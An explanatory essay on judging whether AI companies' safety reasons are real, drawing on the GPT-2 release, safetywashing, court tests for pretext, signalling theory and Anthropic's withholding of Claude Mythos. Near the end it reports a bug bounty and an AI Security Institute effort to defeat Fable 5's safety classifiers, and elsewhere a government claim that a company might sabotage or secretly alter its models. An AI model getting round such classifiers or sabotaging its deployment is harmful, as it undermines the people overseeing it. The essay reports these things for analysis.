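# Showing that a safety or strategic reason is the real reason: records, accounts and measures for AI companies

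## Stated reasons, suspected reasons and mixed motives

AI companies often cite safety or long-term strategy as the reason for a decision that also brings them money, attention or a stronger market position. They have given such reasons for holding back a product, choosing when to raise money, asking governments to regulate them and building more powerful systems. Critics often suspect other motives. This dispute predates the commercial boom in AI, and one early case, from February 2019, left an unusually full public record.

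In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting the next word, because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment, saying it was not sure the decision was right. Many researchers did not believe the stated reason. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, some of whom thought the only motive was media hype. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who founded the Keras software library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. The charge had some basis. The Next Web reproduced a complaint from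 the researcher Matt Gardner that journalists had seen the results early, under embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy mostly approved of the decision because they wanted norms for publishing risky work, even if this particular work was not very risky.

In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time, and it published the full model in November. By then several outsiders had replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. These facts don't settle whether OpenAI held the model back for safety or for publicity. Nine months of studies with outside partners is more work than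 a publicity stunt requires, but OpenAI had already received the press coverage in February, before most of that work. OpenAI may also have sincerely feared misuse, even if the fear turned out to be exaggerated.

### Four kinds of suspected decision

An organisation's *stated reason* is the purpose it gives in public. A *rival reason* is another purpose, such as raising money or gaining capability, that would also explain what it did. The rival reason depends on the kind of decision.

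When a company withholds a product, the suspected reason is publicity. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew the press would give more coverage to a story about dangerous AI, and that this coverage would raise OpenAI's profile and the perceived value of its safety work. The suspected motive can also be commercial, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, invited the same suspicion in 2026 when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model.

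When a company decides when to raise funds, critics suspect that it is seeking the best price. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, expected Anthropic to file within days for a stock listing that would raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, while its leaders were warning that the technology might destroy humanity. Olson treats this combination as a main source of public confusion. The warnings and the sales pitch both rest on the premise that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, so evidence that the leaders believe it does little to show whether concern about the danger or the search for a good price determines the timing.

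Critics accuse companies that ask for rules of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. In September 2026 four leading American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Olson reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had argued that a slowdown the leading laboratories arranged among themselves could preserve their lead.

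The hardest decision to judge is a company's decision to build a stronger system for the sake of safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, gives the usual argument that developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens. The rival reason is that the company wants the stronger system anyway, for the revenue and the capability, and uses safety as a respectable justification. Critics have attacked both the reasoning and the motive. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. The psychologist Gary Marcus attacked the motive, telling Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the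 company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that OpenAI's post was a way to hype its technology and an excuse for releasing it without proper containment. MIRI could be right about the reasoning even if Marcus is wrong about the motive, because people often sincerely believe bad arguments.

### Pretext, mixed motives, self-deception and luck

A company's decision that sounds safe and is also profitable has at least four possible explanations, though people who are suspicious of it usually consider only one, that the company is lying. Any of them could explain OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model.

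The misuse worry may have been a *pretext*, a stated reason that did not drive the decision. On this account, OpenAI wanted headlines, and its staff picked the explanation that would get them.

OpenAI may also have had *mixed motives*, where the stated reason and the rival reason both played a part. Its staff may have worried about misuse and also liked the attention. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, which shows that its writers also had recruitment in mind, though it doesn't prove anything sinister. Mixed motives are probably the most common case in sizeable organisations, and the proportions vary widely. A company might have gone ahead on safety grounds alone, or safety might only have settled a decision it had nearly made for money.

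Another possibility is sincere self-deception, in which decision-makers believe the safety reason because it suits them. A laboratory whose reputation rests on the power of its models has a standing incentive to find them alarming, while one whose income depends on releasing models has an incentive to find them harmless. Nobody at either laboratory needs to scheme, and an investigator who read all their private messages would find only belief in the stated reason. A pattern over many decisions might reveal the self-deception, if the mistakes kept favoring the laboratory's interests.

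Finally, a company's reason may be sincere and also happen to benefit it. In that case, OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 even if nobody had noticed, and the publicity was an unplanned benefit. The investor Gavin Baker took roughly this view of the regulatory proposals that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September 2026. Olson quotes him as sure that Amodei was sincere, although the measures would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Someone can accept that a company is sincere and still disagree with it. Baker opposed the proposals because he did not want a few people to control intelligence.

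The company benefits under all four explanations, so pointing to the benefit, the most common argument in these disputes, cannot show which one is correct.

### Why asking the company does not settle it

When asked for its reason, a company with a pretext will give the same answer as a company with a sincere reason, and both can easily do so. Staff who have deceived themselves will answer honestly but be wrong. People in a company may also have different reasons for the same decision. Seven people, including Amodei, signed the GPT-2 announcement, and each could have weighed misuse, publicity and recruitment differently.

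Six years later, OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who had signed the 2019 announcement and later led the company's policy research, gave incompatible accounts of that decision. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It argued that in such a world developers should practise by treating today's systems with outsized caution, and gave the withholding of GPT-2 as an example. According to Nolan, Brundage denied that any part of the GPT-2 decision rested on a theory of sudden jumps, and said the gradual release foreshadowed the company's current approach. He also suspected that the new account was meant to make past caution look naive, and so raise the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution now.

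Statements from 2019 help a little. The OpenAI announcement discusses fake text, the likelihood that others would copy the work and the need for publication norms, but it doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI, which favours Brundage's account. However, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that a field trying to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. This is close to the idea of practising for AGI, though it does not require a sudden jump. So even insiders' on-the-record accounts of a decision they took part in can leave the reasons for it in dispute. These insiders disagreed only about which safety reason had applied, so their dispute did not address the publicity charge.

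### Two meanings of safetywashing

Critics often reach for the word *safetywashing*, which has two main senses. They call for different evidence.

In its older sense, *safetywashing* means publicity without safety substance. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. His example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. He traced the figures to a book hostile to the company and warned that they might mislead. He expected that as more money and talent flowed into *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, more people would present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. Scholl introduced the word to the online forum where AI safety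 researchers argue, but he may not have coined it, since a commenter under the post remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

Scholl did not think every such case was a fraud. Hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse towels to save water, which also cuts the laundry bill. He guessed that the signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up care about water, but that hotels would care less if utilities were cheaper.

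*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the word its other sense, which is progress in capabilities presented as progress in safety. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. For example, a developer trains a larger model, the model scores higher on a test with "safety" in its name, and the developer reports a safety advance. This can happen without a publicity department or any intention to mislead, if the researchers misread what the test measures. Scholl's AI example was already close to this sense. It was a start-up that was training models to operate every kind of software interface and described this as the safest path to general intelligence.

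To answer a charge of safetywashing in Scholl's sense, a company has to show that its safety work exists and matters. Showing that the work was real and expensive does not answer the charge in the sense Ren and colleagues introduced, because the complaint is that the work mainly made the model more capable. The term's meaning is still changing, and the 2026 paper *Safety Washing* applies it to evaluations that systematically overstate how safe language models are, which is a fault in the tests and may not involve any corporate claim.

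### What the money and the compute buy

A frontier AI company, which builds the most capable general models, pays for skilled staff, data and above all *compute*, the computing power usually measured in hours of AI chip use. It uses compute to run experiments, train new models and answer users' requests. Safety work uses the same compute, for instance when staff test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests or monitor how people use it. The costs are so high that, according to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still spending more cash than they took in in September 2026, while their valuations depended on rapid growth. Both therefore always had a reason to raise money and sell more capable products, whatever their other motives.

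Safety and capability are often not separate lines in the budget, because *dual-purpose work* advances both. The standard example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer in each. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. People dislike insults and dangerous advice, so the method makes the model better behaved. They also prefer answers that are correct, clear and useful, so it makes the model a better product too. Ren and colleagues argue that because humans prefer intelligent assistants, a system that satisfies human preferences may also be far more capable. OpenAI has welcomed this overlap, reporting after about two years of selling access to its models that basic safety research had significant commercial benefits.

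Defenders of this kind of alignment research reply that a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, are different from its alignment, meaning whether people can aim it at the goals they choose. The distinction is conceptually sound, but Ren and colleagues object that it does not show up in the usual tests, where scores for satisfying human preferences rise along with general capability. They contrast this with ordinary computing, where nobody would mistake a faster program for a more secure one.

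The overlap also lets a company choose how to describe its work. It can describe a month of work on human feedback as safety research to regulators and as product development to investors, and both descriptions are true.

### Public trust in September 2026

By the time of the slowdown call, few Americans were inclined to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, in which people tended not to think that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. These questions were about conduct, and someone can believe that a company is sincere but doing too little.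 In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% also thought that slowing AI development, as the companies were asking, would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad one.

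## How to test a stated reason against its rivals

Evidence about a company's motives is useful only if it would be more likely under one explanation than under another. The profit from a decision therefore usually does not show which explanation is right. Investigators can look for better evidence in a fixed order.

An investigator starts by listing every reason that could explain the decision, including the dull ones. Suppose a company withdraws its chatbot's voice-cloning feature and says that fraudsters were using it to impersonate people's relatives on the phone. Critics suspect that the feature was losing money. But an actor might have threatened to sue because one of the voices resembled hers, or the engineers might have needed the chips for something else. An investigator who considers only fraud and losses would miss these other possibilities.

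Next they write down, for each reason, what they would expect to see only if it were the real one. If the reason was fraud, the people who made the decision had probably been reading fraud reports, and the feature should return once the company can block fraudulent calls. If it was money, the company would probably keep the feature for customers who pay enough to cover its cost. If it was the actor's threat, the withdrawal should have come soon after her lawyer's letter. A drop in fraud after the withdrawal doesn't help identify the real reason, because it would happen in every case. It is best to write these expectations down before looking at the evidence, since people can fit almost any detail to almost any motive afterwards.

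Five checks then cover most of what outsiders can hope to find.

Timing can rule out a reason. If the company fixed the withdrawal date in March and the first fraud report arrived in May, fraud did not cause the decision. A report that arrived before the decision would prove much less, because a company looking for an excuse would also wait until it had one.

The relevant cost is what the company lost minus what it gained. Giving up a profitable feature is better evidence of concern about fraud than giving up one that lost money.

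Consistency means treating similar cases alike. If fraudsters also used the company's face-swapping tool, and the company kept selling it because it made money, the fraud explanation looks weak.

It also helps to know who decided. Fraud is a more credible reason for a withdrawal that the fraud team proposed and the finance team resisted than for one that the fraud team learned about only when it was announced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a chief executive can overrule the finance team for reasons unrelated to fraud.

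Finally, most stated reasons imply a condition under which they would no longer apply. If the company said it was waiting for a way to detect cloned voices, and it now has one, it should restore the feature. If it has found a new reason to keep the feature off, it should give that reason. A company that never names a condition can't be checked this way, which is one argument for writing a dated decision record beforehand.

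### How courts look for pretext

American courts have tested stated reasons against their rivals for decades, mostly in employment disputes. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court set out an order of proof that lower courts still use. The company, an aircraft manufacturer, had laid off Green, a Black mechanic. He protested that its employment practices were racist and joined a "stall-in", in which drivers tried to block the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, but it rejected him and cited his part in the protests.

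The justices divided the argument into three steps:

1. The worker shows facts that make discrimination plausible. Green belonged to a racial minority, he had applied for a job he was qualified to do, the company rejected him, and it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason. The stall-in was enough.
3. The worker gets a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

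For the last step, the justices thought it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had committed acts of comparable seriousness against it. They also mentioned the company's earlier treatment of Green and its general record of employing minorities, but warned that general statistics might not settle a particular hiring decision.

The employer's step, stating a reason, is easy, and an AI company has usually done it already in a press release. Finding comparable cases takes most of the work, and it is hard when a laboratory has withheld only one or two models in its history. According to the National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026), the Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to reconsider the McDonnell Douglas framework, although Justices Thomas and Gorsuch had said that it has no basis in the text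 of the statute and is difficult to apply. One of the petitions asked whether a worker has to disprove the employer's stated reason. That would demand a lot of the worker when the employer had two real reasons.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced that situation in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an untenured schoolteacher, had called a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. He had also made an obscene gesture at two students. The school board cited both incidents when it decided not to rehire him. The trial court ordered the board to take him back because the Constitution protected the call and the call had played a substantial part in the decision.

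The justices thought this rule went too far because it could leave Doyle better off than if he had never made the call. A board that would have dropped him anyway would have to keep him. They held that Doyle had to show the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the call. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the same-decision defence.

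The *same-decision test* asks whether an organisation would have decided the same way for the stated reason alone. It carries over well to companies with mixed motives. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated the warning that showing one *could* have reached the same decision is not enough. A company that publishes an excellent safety argument for what it did has shown only that it could have acted for safety. The test also sensibly places the burden of proof on the organisation, because it has the files and its critics don't.

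### The reason that the Supreme Court found contrived

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, and this material badly undermined his stated reason.

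Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the papers connected this early work with voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his job to find the best rationale. The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data, which is odd if it needed the data.

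The majority saw nothing improper in any single step. They accepted that officials take office with policy preferences and look for support for them, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had unstated ones. But taking the evidence together, they concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". They sent the matter back to his department, although a different majority of the justices had found the decision itself reasonable. The government then dropped the question, which, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) noted, probably made the remaining challenges moot.

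Justice Thomas, writing for three dissenters, answered that the evidence proved at most that Ross wanted the question before he settled on a rationale. Ross could still have believed that the question would help enforce the Act. Thomas also warned that political opponents can easily accuse the government of pretext over almost any important decision. He was right that people commonly want something before they find a good argument for it, and that this is often innocent. But without Ross's own efforts there would apparently have been no request for him to grant, so it is hard to believe that he would have added the question for the stated reason alone.

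Federal agencies and companies differ in an important way: what they must disclose. Agencies have a legal duty to disclose the basis of their decisions, and courts normally judge them on the explanation they gave at the time. A company that holds back a product generally has no duty to give the public an explanation or a record. Someone assessing an AI company has its announcements, a few interviews and perhaps a leak, while the equivalent of those 12,000 pages stays inside the company. The absence of a damaging document therefore means little, because nobody outside has been able to look for one. Thomas's argument for giving officials the benefit of the doubt doesn't apply to companies either, since it rested partly on the officials' oath to support the Constitution.

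### Two courts, one dispute and different motives

The 2026 Anthropic litigation used these methods to test the government's stated reason for acting against an AI company. The Department of War had demanded permission to use the Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February the President ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The government's stated reason was that Anthropic might sabotage or secretly alter its models. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for criticism.

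The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. The announcements came one day after Dario Amodei publicly refused the demand, and before the department wrote the four-page memorandum justifying them. The government had also tolerated the same restrictions for two years, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time. The day after Hegseth made the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In court the government also cited a harsh internal memo by Amodei, but the article that made the memo public appeared the day after the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known of the memo earlier. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) adds that officials produced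 almost the whole administrative record within two days.

The government replied, decently enough, that it would not have kept negotiating if it had objected to Anthropic's speech. Lin thought that officials might well have wanted to punish the company publicly and then make a quiet deal. The continued negotiations are a little hard to explain under that theory, but much harder to explain if officials feared sabotage, so they count against the stated reason.

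A month later, a different court took another view of the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that two of three appeal judges in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

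The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were judging different acts. A refused contract term is a good explanation for removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and contract work, but a poor one for banning Claude at agencies with no role in national security or forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. When a decision goes much further than its stated reason requires, the additional measures need a separate explanation.

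### Acts that an insincere company would not copy

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, presents an economic model of when *cheap talk* carries information. Cheap talk means messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect either party's payoff. In the model, a sender who knows the facts makes a claim, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that suits the receiver, and so has a reason to distort the truth. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the messages that the receiver can rely on. In the standard example, the true state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers. If their preferred actions differ by 0.25 or more, the receiver can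 learn nothing from the message.

A company's statement that it cares about safety is close to cheap talk, except where the law punishes false statements.

Michael Spence had described an alternative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be. But if studying is less of a burden for able people, there may be a level of education that is worth the trouble only for them. Employers can then use that level to pick out able applicants, even if the education taught them nothing useful. A burdensome act is evidence of a quality in this way only if it is more burdensome, on balance, for people who lack that quality.

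A *costly signal* of safety works in the same way. Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to a company and that an act of caution costs 80. A sincere company also values the safety result at 40, so its net cost is 80 − 40 = 40, which is less than 50, and it acts. An insincere company puts no value on the result, so it faces the full cost of 80 and does not act. Anyone who sees a company act can therefore infer that it is sincere. With these values, the signal works at any cost between 50 and 90. Below 50 both companies would act, and above 90 neither would, so declining an act that costs more than 90 does not show that a company is insincere.

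The signal fails when the act's other benefits offset enough of its cost. Suppose the same act of caution also brings in 60 from new customers or a higher share price. The insincere company's net cost falls to 20, less than the 50 it gains from being believed, so it acts too. Here, any side benefit above 30 ruins the signal. The signal also fails if being believed becomes valuable enough, for instance shortly before a company sells shares. Anyone who cites a sacrifice as proof of sincerity therefore has to estimate what the company got back, but outsiders often know the gross cost much better than the net cost.

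Even a working signal shows only that the company values the result. It might value the result because it fears lawsuits.

### Combining the evidence

An investigator usually ends up with several conflicting pieces of evidence, and can combine them using Bayes' rule. The investigator starts with *prior odds*, the odds they would give before seeing the evidence, and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no.

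Take the voice-cloning company again, and ask whether it would have withdrawn the feature because of fraud alone. All the numbers here are illustrative. The investigator begins with even odds, 1 to 1, and learns the following:

- Senior staff discussed withdrawing the feature because of fraud before the actor's lawyer wrote to them. The investigator gives this a 60% chance if fraud alone would have been enough and a 20% chance if not, a ratio of 3.
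- A year earlier the company had withdrawn a profitable feature over similar fraud. The chances are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2.
- The company now has a reliable way to detect cloned voices, which was its stated condition, and the feature is still off. The chances are 10% and 40%, a ratio of 0.25.

The odds become 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The evidence slightly favours the company, but it neither proves nor disproves the stated reason. A sceptic who began at 1 to 4 would end at about 27%. The investigator and the sceptic can disagree about the starting odds and still agree on how strong the evidence is.

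Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known. Suppose two former employees describe the early discussion of fraud, but both learned of it from the same email. Counting the ratio of 3 twice would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, although the investigator has learned almost nothing new. The second account should get a ratio close to 1. The census case contains a less obvious example. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Commerce staff had helped with the Justice Department's letter and that the letter asked specifically for a census question. The justices thought the staff's influence might explain the wording. An investigator who has already counted the staff's help should therefore give the wording little extra weight.

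### When the motive does not matter

Some people will object that a company's real reason doesn't matter if the decision is right. If a company holds back a dangerous model only to get publicity, criminals still can't use the model.

The objection is correct when outsiders can judge the decision on its merits and do not depend on what the company does next. If a company repairs a security flaw, other people can test the repair, and it doesn't matter whether the programmer wanted to protect users or get promoted. Motive is sometimes irrelevant in law too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the appeal judges in Washington read their statute as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of why, and so rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a bad motive.

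A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. If only the company has seen a model it calls dangerous, the public cannot judge whether withholding the model was right, and has to ask whether the people describing the danger had reasons to exaggerate it.

Reasons also matter when a decision continues over time. A company that withholds a model because it fears misuse should release it when the danger has passed, while one that wants publicity may release it when the publicity runs out. Until one of those things happens, both companies behave the same way. A government that relaxes a rule in return for a promise of caution is relying on the company to stay cautious when caution no longer benefits it.

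A false reason can also waste other people's effort, even when the decision was a good one. If the company dropped voice cloning because it lost money but publicly blamed fraud, engineers elsewhere might spend a year building a better fraud detector in the hope of getting the feature back.

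## A withheld model and a delayed stock listing, tested

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public and gave the model's skill at hacking as the reason. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not list its shares that year, citing safety. Each company also had financial reasons, and each made a series of dated statements, so outsiders can run most of the checks for pretext. The statements support Anthropic's reason better than OpenAI's, but they don't settle either case.

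### Why Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. In the system card, its technical report on the model, Anthropic described the reason more broadly, as a large increase in capabilities.

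Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good. The project began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

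Anthropic also said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models of this class before releasing them more widely. Outsiders could therefore watch whether a wider release came after the safeguards. But they had no earlier rule to compare the decision with, because Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, had not required the restriction.

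### Compute, price and publicity

The most serious rival reason is a shortage of compute. Waters attributed this explanation to Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, in the Financial Times column *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*. Schneier said Anthropic was already straining to meet demand for its coding agent and would not have had the capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. His explanation is a well-informed inference from outside the company, and Waters gave no capacity figures to support it.

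Dario Amodei has replied that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's compute. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Schneier, because restricting the model to 50 organisations keeps its compute use low. To take invented numbers, if those organisations kept 0.5% of the company's chips busy and a general release would have brought 60 times as much use, the release would have needed 30% of the chips. If Amodei meant the compute used to train the model, his answer is even less relevant to how much compute serving the public would take.

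Better evidence comes from a draft of the announcement that Anthropic accidentally left in an unsecured data store. A reporter found it on 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described a plan to start with a small group of users and give defenders a head start, because the model could help hackers run large attacks. So Anthropic did not invent the hacking reason in April to answer critics. But the draft also described the model as not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes it as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promising to make it much more efficient before then.

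In the draft, a general release had to wait for lower running costs, but in the April announcement it had to wait for safeguards. The change could have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic said in April that it had found the thousands of flaws over the previous few weeks, and its staff may have become more worried about hacking after they wrote the draft. The draft was also marketing copy, not a record of what the decision-makers discussed. Still, a reader of the April announcement would not have learned that running costs were also an obstacle.

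The leak makes mixed motives likely. Even if the model had been mediocre at hacking, Anthropic would probably have delayed a general release until the model was cheaper to run. The same-decision test is whether Anthropic would have withheld a cheap model because of its hacking ability alone. Either reason could have been sufficient on its own, so evidence that the cost was enough is only weak evidence that the hacking ability was not.

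A shortage would also reduce what the restriction cost Anthropic. If all its chips were busy, it could serve Mythos to the public only by taking chips away from products that customers were already paying for. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $10 running the coding agent and $12 running Mythos. Withholding Mythos then costs $2 per chip-hour, which an insincere company could easily afford. The lost revenue is therefore a strong costly signal only if Anthropic had chips to spare.

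The evidence for price as a motive is weaker. Waters pointed out that access to a scarce model can be a commercial advantage, because software companies that can't tell customers their products have passed a check by Mythos may lose out to rivals that can. Scarcity could also bring AI companies higher profit margins. But Anthropic gave away use worth up to $100 million at list price, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. Serving that use presumably cost Anthropic less. Two months later it released a stronger model at 40% of the price. A company trying to keep a scarce product expensive probably wouldn't have done either.

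Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, and critics had suspected OpenAI of seeking it with GPT-2. Waters thought the mystique around Mythos helped Anthropic answer the worry that AI models are becoming interchangeable, which matters to investors before a stock listing. In June CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, above OpenAI's. The model also gave Anthropic access to senior officials in Washington. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while the government was still fighting his company in court over the supply chain designation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated the meeting as a sign that relations were improving. The benefits were large, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic planned for them.

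### Whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said

If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, publicity would be a much better explanation for withholding the model. Outsiders could not easily check at first, but the British government's AI Security Institute did evaluate the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* was therefore not quite right to complain that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

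The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, since an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributed this view to some published results coming from an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and to several of the tests being too easy to tell two strong models apart.

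The reviewers had no test of finding flaws that was still hard enough, so they counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing's heavy new spending on the search may explain part of this rise, because older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier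 models had been too, and that its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Anthropic was right about the leap in exploiting flaws, but the evidence for a leap in finding them is thin. The most striking number in the April announcement, thousands of flaws, is about finding them. Schneier had said that Anthropic could equally well have raised the alarm six months earlier or later. That fits the record on finding flaws, since Anthropic's researchers had already claimed 500 serious ones with Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could use, but it fits the record on exploiting them much less well.

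The review makes it hard to maintain one version of the critics' case, that Anthropic made up a danger to get attention. It doesn't establish Anthropic's motive for withholding the model, because a company short of compute can also have a dangerous model, and would then be glad to cite the danger as its reason.

### What the release of Fable 5 adds

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no safeguards sufficient. Anthropic described Fable 5 as one configuration of a new model, so it was not Mythos Preview with safeguards added. The other configuration, Mythos 5, had some of the safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners.

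The safeguards are separate AI systems called classifiers, which check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests. It reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a method that reliably defeated the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

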